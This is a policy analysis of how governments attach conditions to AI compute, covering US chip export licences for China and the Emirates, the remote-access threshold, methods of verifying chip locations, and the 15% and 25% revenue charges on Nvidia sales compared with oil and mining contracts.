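A foreign government can order a supplier to hand over a customer's data, or to stop serving the customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

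Orders to stop service usually come from sanctions law, and suppliers sometimes act on sanctions without receiving an order. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's email and other services in India. It restored them after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. The same year, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, but Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court.

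| Term | Secret order to disclose data | Order to stop service |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on suspension | Does not apply | Supplier breaks it and may owe damages |
| Reserved hours | Do not help | State loses the hours and should stop paying |
| Duty to notify the state | Yields while secrecy lasts | Usually works, perhaps at very short notice |
| Encryption keys that only the state holds | Supplier can hand over only unreadable files | Protect stored files but do not restore service |
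| Up-to-date copy with another provider | Does not help | State keeps its data but needs other chips |
| Right to switch | Does not help | Of little use once access has ended |

A contract clause that bans suspension of service cannot make a supplier disobey its own government. Many contracts excuse a company from a duty that the law forbids it to perform. The state buying the service can remove that excuse where the law is foreign, and its courts can then award damages against the supplier's local assets. The supplier would weigh those damages against fines at home and possible prosecution of its executives, and would probably obey its home government. The clause is still worth having because it gives the supplier a reason to contest an order to suspend service or ask for an exemption, and the damages may pay for part of the state's move to another supplier.

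The Data Act requires providers to try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when access would conflict with European law. Providers must also tell the customer about a request before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary to make it effective. That large exception covers the circumstances in which Israel wanted its coded payment.

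If a provider is ordered to hand over data or cut off service, only the contract terms already carried out survive. If the state holds the only encryption keys, the provider cannot hand over readable data. This works well for stored files, but AI work also requires chips that keep data encrypted during processing. A copy with another provider protects against a sudden cut-off. Ruohonen and colleagues consider such a cut-off very unlikely but catastrophic, and note that even migration would then be impossible. The copy has to be recent. The Data Act makes transfers free for customers who leave a provider, but the first provider may still charge its transfer costs to a customer who uses two providers side by side.

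The EU's gigafactory tender instead restricts who may run the machine. The coordinating company must be under European control, critical operations must take place in the EU with the operator's own staff, and operational data must not be subject to foreign judicial or security demands "de jure and de facto". A US court has much less power over an operator with no American parent. But The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. All three are American, and Washington could order them to withhold replacement chips or firmware updates from a site it could not otherwise reach.

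## Conditions attached to chip export licences

The US government can set conditions on a foreign site because it licenses the export of the chips inside it. A seller that wants to ship a controlled chip tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what the chip can do, who will receive it and what it is for. BIS and the departments it consults can refuse the application, grant it, or grant it with conditions. The seller accepts duties of its own and collects promises from the foreign buyer in exchange for permission to make a sale that would otherwise be illegal.

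The buyer usually signs nothing with the US government, but US law still binds it because the duties apply to whoever holds the chip. If the buyer passes the chip on without authorisation, BIS can fine it on its own authority, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, while an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. A firm with no American assets may be able to ignore the fine, but it would find it harder to ignore being put on the Entity List, the US blacklist that cuts companies off from controlled goods.

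How much the government can ask of a seller depends on the seller's options if it refuses. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", so a seller had little to gain by promising anything. Three rules in 2026 changed what sellers and buyers could get and what they had to give in return.

### January: Nvidia's H200 and China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which doesn't guarantee approval, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the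 number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 and H200 each perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each has a TPP of about 16,000.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It picks a sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The condition suits its purpose, although the laboratory earns fees from the sale it checks, much as FedRAMP's assessors do. Contractors in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the testing requirement also brings the chips through a US port, where The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) expects a 25% tariff to apply.

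The volume limit is 50% of American sales. The rule's introduction describes this as a share of the product shipped, but the legal text measures it in total processing performance (TPP), counted from the first commercial shipment in the United States up to the date of the application. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, or 9.6 billion TPP, China could receive 4.8 billion TPP, or 300,000 H200s. That is about three of the EU's large gigafactories after expansion. The limit rises as Americans buy more H200s and is not directly tied to how much computing power in China would be dangerous. The text also seems to count all exporters' shipments to China, in which case a reseller would need Nvidia's figures to show that the limit had been met.

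The seller must also certify that its exports will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It can support the first claim with its order book, but the second is much harder to certify when demand exceeds what the factories can make, because almost any production line making chips for China could have served an American customer instead.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud provider, that list covers nearly all its customers. The provider must also undertake not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This is the most ambitious term in the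 rule because it covers what the chips are used to produce. It fits poorly with practice in China, where leading developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer that trained a model on rented H200s and published its weights would appear to break the condition.

BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. The rule requires no reports after delivery and no inspection in China, although BIS can add conditions to a particular licence. BIS expects about 100 more applications a year and estimates the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems far too low for an application with nine certifications, several of which depend on a foreign company's records.

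The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so a company in Shanghai has a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shanghai than to its own data centre in Johor.

### July: licence-free supply to the Emirates

US conditions on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates depend on who receives the chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out a rule, in force since 10 July 2026, that lets approved recipients receive advanced chips without a licence. Anyone else in the country still needs one. The approved recipients are government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), and two Emirati firms, the AI group G42 and its cloud company Core42. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify automatically.

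A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, which considers the company's ability to comply and its track record. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS expects the list to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, and values the saving in paperwork at $950. Each of those applications would have let the government ask questions or add a condition. With an approved list, the government asks most of its questions once, and its main sanction afterwards is to remove the company from the list.

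Under the rule, approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply like any other company. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. Elsewhere, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a new American subsidiary would probably not be enough.

The condition would give Washington more control over the two firms. It can already control what they receive, and if they became American companies, US law would also cover what they do abroad. This would be a considerable sacrifice for the Emirates, because G42 is central to the country's AI plans. The formal penalty for missing the deadline is mild, since the firms could reapply and have an answer in about a month. But Washington alone would decide, and by then the firms might have bought land and power for chips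 they could no longer import freely.

Approved exports remain subject to the rules on forbidden users and uses, so the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November for serving Chinese companies remotely also applied to G42's data centres.

### Assurances between governments

The Emirati arrangement started with promises by companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in close consultation with both governments. It committed them to security and compliance standards, and press reports at the time said that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence of compliance it requires. It was probably enforced mainly through export licensing, because Microsoft needed a licence to bring advanced chips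 into the country and G42 depended on Microsoft.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed an AI cooperation framework, which the July rule cites as its basis. G42 can let American inspectors into its facilities, but only the UAE government can share customs records, prosecute local smugglers or permit foreign officials to work in the country. BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with the local authorities.

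The White House said that under the framework the Emirates had also committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered making this a general rule. According to press reports from March, a draft would have let small shipments through with a light review and set stricter conditions for larger buyers. If a company wanted more than about 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and match the project with investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft later that month.

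A general rule requiring investment in the United States in return for chips would have asked allies to pay for access they already had. It also mixed security with a different aim. A security assurance makes it less likely that chips end up in the wrong hands, but investing in a data centre in Texas does not make one in France more secure. A state that can get through the review by investing may also expect less scrutiny afterwards. The investment condition survives in individual deals, where Washington can set it according to how much the other side wants the chips.

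Malaysia has a licence requirement and faces a threat of consequences if it tolerates evasion. The National Law Review reports that BIS, when reviewing applications under the November rule, will consider how well a country controls exports and cooperates on enforcement, so Malaysia's conduct affects its companies' chances of approval even without an agreement.

### November: the 750-chip threshold

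Under the November rule on remote access, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million TPP. Katten lists the restricted countries as Macau and 24 states under US arms embargoes, China among them. At about 16,000 TPP a chip, the arithmetic is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for the H100 and H200. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold falls to about 333 chips.

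For an AI developer, 750 H100s is a small number of chips. At their rated power, they draw about half a megawatt. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2% of the reporting threshold in the lapsed American plans. So the rule covers far more than the training of the largest models. It also covers a medium-sized company that rents chips to answer its users' questions.

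The threshold is based on capacity, regardless of duration, so nobody has to estimate how heavily the chips were used. But renting 800 chips for an afternoon appears to count the same as renting them for a year.

It is less clear whose chips to add together. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their combined 16 million TPP is over the threshold, but each has only 1.6 million. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests that the start-ups would be counted separately. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to access for "companies", which could mean all ten together. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

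The licence threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool. An operator with 400 chips for one Chinese customer in Johor and 400 in Jakarta therefore needs a licence if it runs the two sites as one. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold. If the customer used its own software to train one model across the ten sites, it would arguably be linking them, but the operators would not know.

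### Passing the customer check up the chain

The rule also covers access on behalf of companies that did not sign the contract. If a start-up in Dubai rents 1,000 chips in Johor and uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the access is "for" the Chinese company, and the supplier needs a licence if it knows or has reason to know this. The supplier must be able to produce information on the data centre's own checks of who owns its customers.

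The start-up therefore has to give the information to the data centre, which has to pass it to the chip supplier, which shows it to BIS on request. Only the start-up knows about Shenzhen, and its contract may not require it to tell anyone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protection they now need. Katten recommends new contracts that ban restricted use and resale and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. The US government thus gets private companies to write audit clauses into contracts it will probably never see.

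One exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which a data centre cannot observe. A supplier needs no licence for chips that serve only a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks products, posts or videos for users. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the parties have made. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommenders and a popular chatbot. If it rented 5,000 chips to rank videos and trained the chatbot on them at night, the exemption would no longer apply, but the operator would see only that the chips were busy. Katten adds that the rule's introduction, unlike its legal text, implies that existing operators serving recommenders will need a licence after 90 days.

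BIS also maintains that much of this was already illegal. Since October 2023 it has required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. The agency now argues that this phrase always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of the computing power. The agency also invites violators to report themselves. The industry had reason to believe otherwise, because the agency's old advice on renting out capacity dated from 2009 and BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that BIS is presenting a new rule as an old one. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims contestable.

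If a court accepted the agency's reading, data centres in Southeast Asia could be liable for business they had thought lawful. A customer in an ordinary contract cannot reinterpret a term three years later and then prosecute the supplier for breaking it. The risk of such liability will probably make foreign buyers more cautious about any American licence, even a generous one.

BIS must enforce the rule but apparently did not write it. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

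### Monthly reports and the lost inventory logs

Shipments to American companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil require monthly reports instead of a licence. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS would learn from them, for instance, that 2,000 chips went to an American cloud company's site in Johor in March, but not whether the chips were still there in September.

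The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, a programme that could have provided an answer to that question. Under it, BIS vetted a data centre company once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, expanded the programme. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it offered companies from the United States and close allies a "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere, and also created a "national" status, which allowed building in specified places up to a specified size. Universal members had to keep at least 75% of their controlled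 chips in the United States and allied countries. BIS explained in its guidance that the owner of the chips had to apply because different companies often own the building, guard it and own the machines. This was sensible, since the owner is most likely to have an accurate inventory.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed both the framework and the data centre programme. A general validated end-user programme remains. If few data centres had joined, the United States lost little data, but it lost a working legal model for regular inventory reports.

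Suppose a site has received 4,000 chips over two years, but an inspector finds only 3,200. The owner says that 500 are away for repair and 300 have moved to a sister site. BIS's export records show only that 4,000 arrived, and its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. With two years of half-yearly inventory reports, the inspector could check whether the repairs and the move were recorded when they supposedly happened. Without those reports, the owner could make up the explanation on the day of the inspection.

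### Documents, visits, video and signal delay

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check where an exported chip is. The ratings are their own.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, chains of resellers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Needs trained staff |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, only to set up | Staged or AI-generated footage |
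| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged scenes |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Takes working chips out of service |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Cannot follow chips in transit or storage |

An auditor traces documents by taking a random sample of chips and following each one through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts to the final site. Much of the reading could be automated. The method works best for sales made directly by American companies, because a foreign reseller may refuse to show its records.

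An inspector visiting a site usually needs to check only a sample of serial numbers against the export records. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to pick about 300 numbers for the same chance. The inspector has to choose the numbers and probe the machines as well as read the labels, since prosecutors allege that companies have already deceived inspectors.

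Inspecting chips by video saves the auditor a journey. An auditor who directs the tour live can ask the person holding the camera to turn left, open a rack and read out a number, which is harder to fake than prepared footage. Auditors can also check without video by naming a few serial numbers and requiring the owner to send those chips back at short notice. An owner who had smuggled them to another country would struggle to return them in time. However, this check also deprives honest owners of a few chips for a while, and perhaps of the servers that contain them.

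Signal delay uses the cryptographic key that Nvidia builds into each advanced chip. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres, a range that includes Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay, but this only makes the chip appear further away. A computer in Johor cannot reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen unless somebody has extracted the chip's key. A slow reply proves little, since the cause may be a poor connection, and a chip that is switched off does not reply at all. The state therefore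 has to treat a long period without replies as a reason for a visit.

The two researchers recommend combining the methods, with signal delay measured continuously, video used for periodic checks, and visits reserved for high-risk exports and anomalies. This seems right, but it works only if there are enough visits for a smuggler to fear one.

### What inspections cost, and who would do them

Avellar and Grunewald write that inspections are labour-intensive and costly, and that BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would still not be enough. It is also unclear how systematically BIS reviews the documents it is entitled to see.

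The cost of visits looks smaller when compared with the value of the trade they would protect. Richardson and colleagues counted 775 data centre projects outside the United States, many of which probably have few advanced chips. Sending two inspectors to each one for a week every year, including travel, would take 1,550 inspector-weeks, or about 34 full-time staff. At $300,000 a year each for salary, travel and overheads, they would cost about $10 million, around 2% of the requested budget. These are rough assumptions, and a large campus would need more than two people. But even five times that amount would be less than the price of 2,000 chips at $30,000 each.

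A shortage of trained inspectors and the need for the host government's consent are probably bigger obstacles to visits than money. Inspectors need to recognise a working AI server and speak the local language, and training them takes time. Private auditors could add people if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up a system to accredit them, but they have even less right than US officials to insist on entering a building in another country.

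Congress has considered making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to report signs of diversion. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Nvidia is developing its own location-verification software, so the technology may become available without a law, but a law would matter most for buyers who prefer not to switch the software on.

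### The importing state's objection

Importing states complain that such checks give the exporter's government control over machines in their territory. China has objected most strongly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American politicians called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

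The complaint is fairly weak against location checks alone. A chip's reply to a timing signal shows roughly how far it is from the server, and nothing about the work it is doing. The host state can also benefit. Malaysia's trade minister has had to ask Washington who is buying chips in his own country, and location checks would give him part of the answer if both governments received the results. Many buyers would also get no chips without such conditions. A state whose companies are not diverting chips gives up little by proving it, and may get easier terms in return, as the Emirates did.

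The January rule calls for a Chinese cloud provider to give a foreign government the names of its remote users, and the November rule can require a data centre in Johor to disclose who owns its customers. A government may reasonably regard that information as commercial intelligence. For usage reports, Heim and colleagues suggest that another government pass on only an agreed part. That remedy might work with the Emirates but not with China.

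*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for small security blocks on the chip that hold a usage allowance and reduce it with each authorised computation. If a licensor had to renew the allowance, it could enforce a licence condition without sending inspectors, but it could also stop a hospital's or an army's computers during an unrelated dispute. No working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

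The same paper lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware, and argues for seals that show tampering, like those used in international nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof chips. An importing state could accept a seal more easily than a switch that turns the chips off, because the machines would keep running while the two governments argued about a broken seal.

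## Bonuses, royalties and revenue shares

A government that licenses, funds or hosts compute can also ask for money. Since 2025 the United States has asked chip companies for a share of their sales to China, much as an oil-producing state takes a share of each barrel. States earn revenue from oil and mining contracts in four main ways, and each gives them a reason to check different things.

### How a resource contract pays the state

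A signature bonus is a fixed sum that the company pays when it signs the contract. The state keeps it even if the well is dry or the price collapses, but gets nothing more if the price doubles. The state only has to check that the money arrived, although it needs geological data or an auction to judge how much to ask for.

A royalty is a share of the volume or value the company produces. If it is a percentage of value, the payment halves when the price halves. The state needs a meter it trusts to measure how much leaves the site, and a benchmark price to value it, because a company can sell cheaply to its own subsidiary abroad.

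Under production sharing, the company pays for exploration and equipment, recovers those costs from the output, and splits the rest with the state. The state then shares the risk of high costs as well as low prices, and has to check what the company spent.

A state can also take equity (shares) in the project. The state gets dividends only after the company has paid its costs, may have to put up part of the investment, and carries the same risks as any other shareholder. It needs the company's full accounts, and a seat on the board can help it get them.

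Suppose a project earns $1,000 million in a year. The state takes a 10% royalty, the company recovers costs of $400 million, and the state takes 60% of the remainder:

100 + 60% × (1,000 − 100 − 400) = $400 million

If the company overstates its costs by $100 million, the state receives

100 + 60% × (1,000 − 100 − 500) = $340 million

The table shows how each form of payment would respond to this overstatement and to a fall in the price. It includes the bonus and the shareholding for comparison.

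| Payment to the state ($m) | As planned | Price falls 20% | Costs overstated by $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bonus of $100m | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Royalty of 10% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 60% of what remains after royalty and costs | 300 | 192 | 240 |
| 20% shareholding in the company's remaining profit | 40 | 26 | 32 |

The company can overstate its costs without forging anything. For example, it can rent a drilling rig from a sister firm for $150 million when the market rate is $50 million, and the invoice will match the bank statement. To catch this, an auditor needs access to the sister firm's books or to outside prices. Production-sharing contracts therefore carry strong audit rights. The state has good reason to use them, since an audit that costs $2 million and finds the extra $100 million brings the state $60 million.

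Mining contracts usually rely more on ordinary profit tax than on production sharing. According to *The Future of Resource Taxation* (Readhead, Tarus and colleagues, 2023), governments expect most of their mining revenue to come from corporate income tax, followed by royalties. Royalties arrive earlier and more predictably than profit tax, which companies can reduce by shifting profits abroad. The International Monetary Fund estimates that African countries lose up to $730 million a year in this way.

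The terms also have to work when the price changes. Lou Wells, who taught at Harvard Business School, gives an example in *Drafting Better Contracts*, a guide from CONNEX, which helps governments negotiate. When oil reached about $140 a barrel in the 2000s, governments that had signed contracts in the mid-1990s, with oil in the mid-teens, raised their take, and some companies went to arbitration. Wells suggests royalties or taxes that rise with the price, so that neither side has to reopen the contract.

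### The 15% share of H20 sales

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed, so it had a strong reason to accept almost any terms to regain the market. In August Nvidia received licences, and both it and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Like a royalty, the payment depended on sales, whether or not the seller made a profit.

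President Trump said that Nvidia should "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release", according to a letter to him from three members of Congress who wanted the deal reversed (Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies.

The payment had almost no legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind US chip controls, bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former export-control official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority was "murky", even if the arrangements were side deals outside the licensing process. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, called the payment in effect an export tax, which the US Constitution appears to forbid.

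The government also published no rule. Nvidia's finance chief said in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15%, and TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported that the company was waiting for a formal rule. By February 2026, Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the August licences, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

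No one has made public any information or safety conditions that the government obtained through the 15% share. The H20 chip did not change between April and August. The president said he granted the release for money, though trade talks with Beijing may also have influenced the decision.

### Why the 25% charge is an import tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut. This time the government built a legal structure for the deal. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) examines that structure. ECRA bars fees on export licences and the Constitution bars duties on exports, but the government can tax imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

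The chips therefore had to be imported into the United States, and the laboratory test required by the January 2026 licensing rule brings them there. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the easier review also applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial.

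The day before that rule took effect, Trump signed the tariff proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It puts a 25% duty on H200-class chips but exempts those for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim on goods they re-export. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips passing through the United States on their way abroad.

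The proclamation's stated reason is that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. A duty on chips for Chinese customers does little to change that. Supporters can reply that a company could avoid the duty by making the chips in America, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232. Opponents can argue that nobody would import these chips if the government did not require testing in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes media reports that the test was widely understood to be a way of getting the chips imported.

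The ban on export taxes raises a similar question. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because they burdened the act of exporting, but it allows a user fee that matches the cost of a government service. The 25% charge can hardly be such a fee, since checking an application for 10,000 chips does not cost a thousand times as much as checking one for ten.

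No court has yet ruled on the charge. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that many others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers who wait longer for chips, and states whose tax revenue falls along with Nvidia's profit. For most of them the harm comes from the licence, so they would have to show that the government would not have granted it without the money, and Trump's statements help them do that.

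### What the tariff has raised

For months the tariff raised almost nothing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia's sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, were below 1% of its $89 billion data centre revenue. In the next quarter these sales reached $2.4 billion. If customs valued the chips at their selling price, the duty on both quarters together would be at most about $820 million, roughly what the federal government spends in an hour.

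CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia told analysts on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Beijing had also been restricting imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of those sales, or the chips came from someone else, or the number is wrong.

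The tariff did provide a little information. Each import produces a customs declaration of quantity and value, which BIS could compare with the exporter's own figures for the limit on sales to China. The laboratory test is also a real safety condition, though a laboratory in Taiwan could probably have done it just as well. But a state that collects $7,500 on a $30,000 chip earns more as more chips leave, which gives it a reason to loosen the volume limit in the same policy. That incentive is weak at present because the sums are small.

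The duty goes to the Treasury, not to BIS. At the autumn rate of sales, one quarter's duty could have reached $600 million, more than the agency's requested budget for all of fiscal year 2027. Spending a small part of it on inspectors would have given the duty some connection to security.

### Gulf investment in return for chips

The Gulf states promised investment instead of a share of sales. The Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion that May and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. Most of this money has no direct link to chips, unlike the Emirati promise to match data centres at home with equally large American ones.

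No statute makes such investment a condition of an export licence, and the pledges are political promises that no court would enforce. They still affected when licences were granted. According to press reports in October 2025, licences for Nvidia chips had waited for months while Washington pressed the Emirates to settle the investment details. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

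In this case the money came in addition to safety terms. Investment may make those terms easier to enforce, since a company that owns half of a data centre in Texas cannot ignore a BIS fine. But it also means that some Americans would lose from a dispute, including the builders, the local government and the company's American partners. The US government would probably find it harder to blacklist a firm that was financing several gigawatts of data centres in the United States.

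### Does a payment sell the control?

The best argument for charging for a licence is that it is worth a great deal to its holder. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 75%, a $30,000 chip brings in $22,500 above the cost of making it. If the government has already decided that a sale is acceptable, a $7,500 duty takes a third of that margin for the public without reducing security. Without the duty, Nvidia's shareholders receive the whole gain from the government's decision. The duty also makes each Chinese order less profitable than an equivalent American one, which may encourage the company to serve Americans first.

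A government can also bargain by offering to give back some of the money it collects. Suppose the duty were 25% for an exporter that provided nothing after delivery, and 10% for one whose chips responded to regular location checks. On 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, the difference would be $45 million, which would give the exporter a strong reason to persuade customers to leave the location-checking software on. Congress would almost certainly have to authorise such a scheme, given the ban on fees.

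The objection to the payment is that a chip is just as dangerous whoever receives 25% of its price. ECRA allows controls on goods that could add significantly to another country's military potential. If the H200 is that dangerous, the government should refuse the licence, and if it is not, the government has no security reason to require one. Kessler defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem under controlled conditions. That is a reason to allow the sales, but it would apply equally without the duty.

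This dilemma is a little too simple, because many exports fall between its two cases, and a condition can make a doubtful sale acceptable if it reduces the danger. The testing, customer lists and volume limits in the H200 policy are at least meant to do that, whereas the 25% share is the same however careful the buyer is. The accusation that the government sold a security control is therefore strong against the H20 deal, where payment was the only known condition, and weaker against the H200 policy as a whole.

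Revenue shares also make it harder for the United States to justify chip controls to other governments. It asks Malaysia to police American chips on security grounds. Malaysian officials who have watched Washington release a controlled chip in return for a share of the revenue may reasonably wonder whether its concern about their own data centres is security or payment.

### Profit sharing and the Intel stake

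The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and the government attached a condition similar to production sharing to the larger grants. Under the Commerce Department's funding notice of February 2023, a company that received more than $150 million in direct funding had to share part of its returns with the government if they exceeded the project's forecast by an agreed margin. The government's share could not exceed 75% of the grant.

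Under this term, a company had to show the department its financial model to get the money. The term also created conflicting incentives, because a company that forecast high profits would be less likely to have to share them but would have a weaker case for a large subsidy. As in the oil example, the department would have had to check whether a company was shifting costs from its other factories to the subsidised one.

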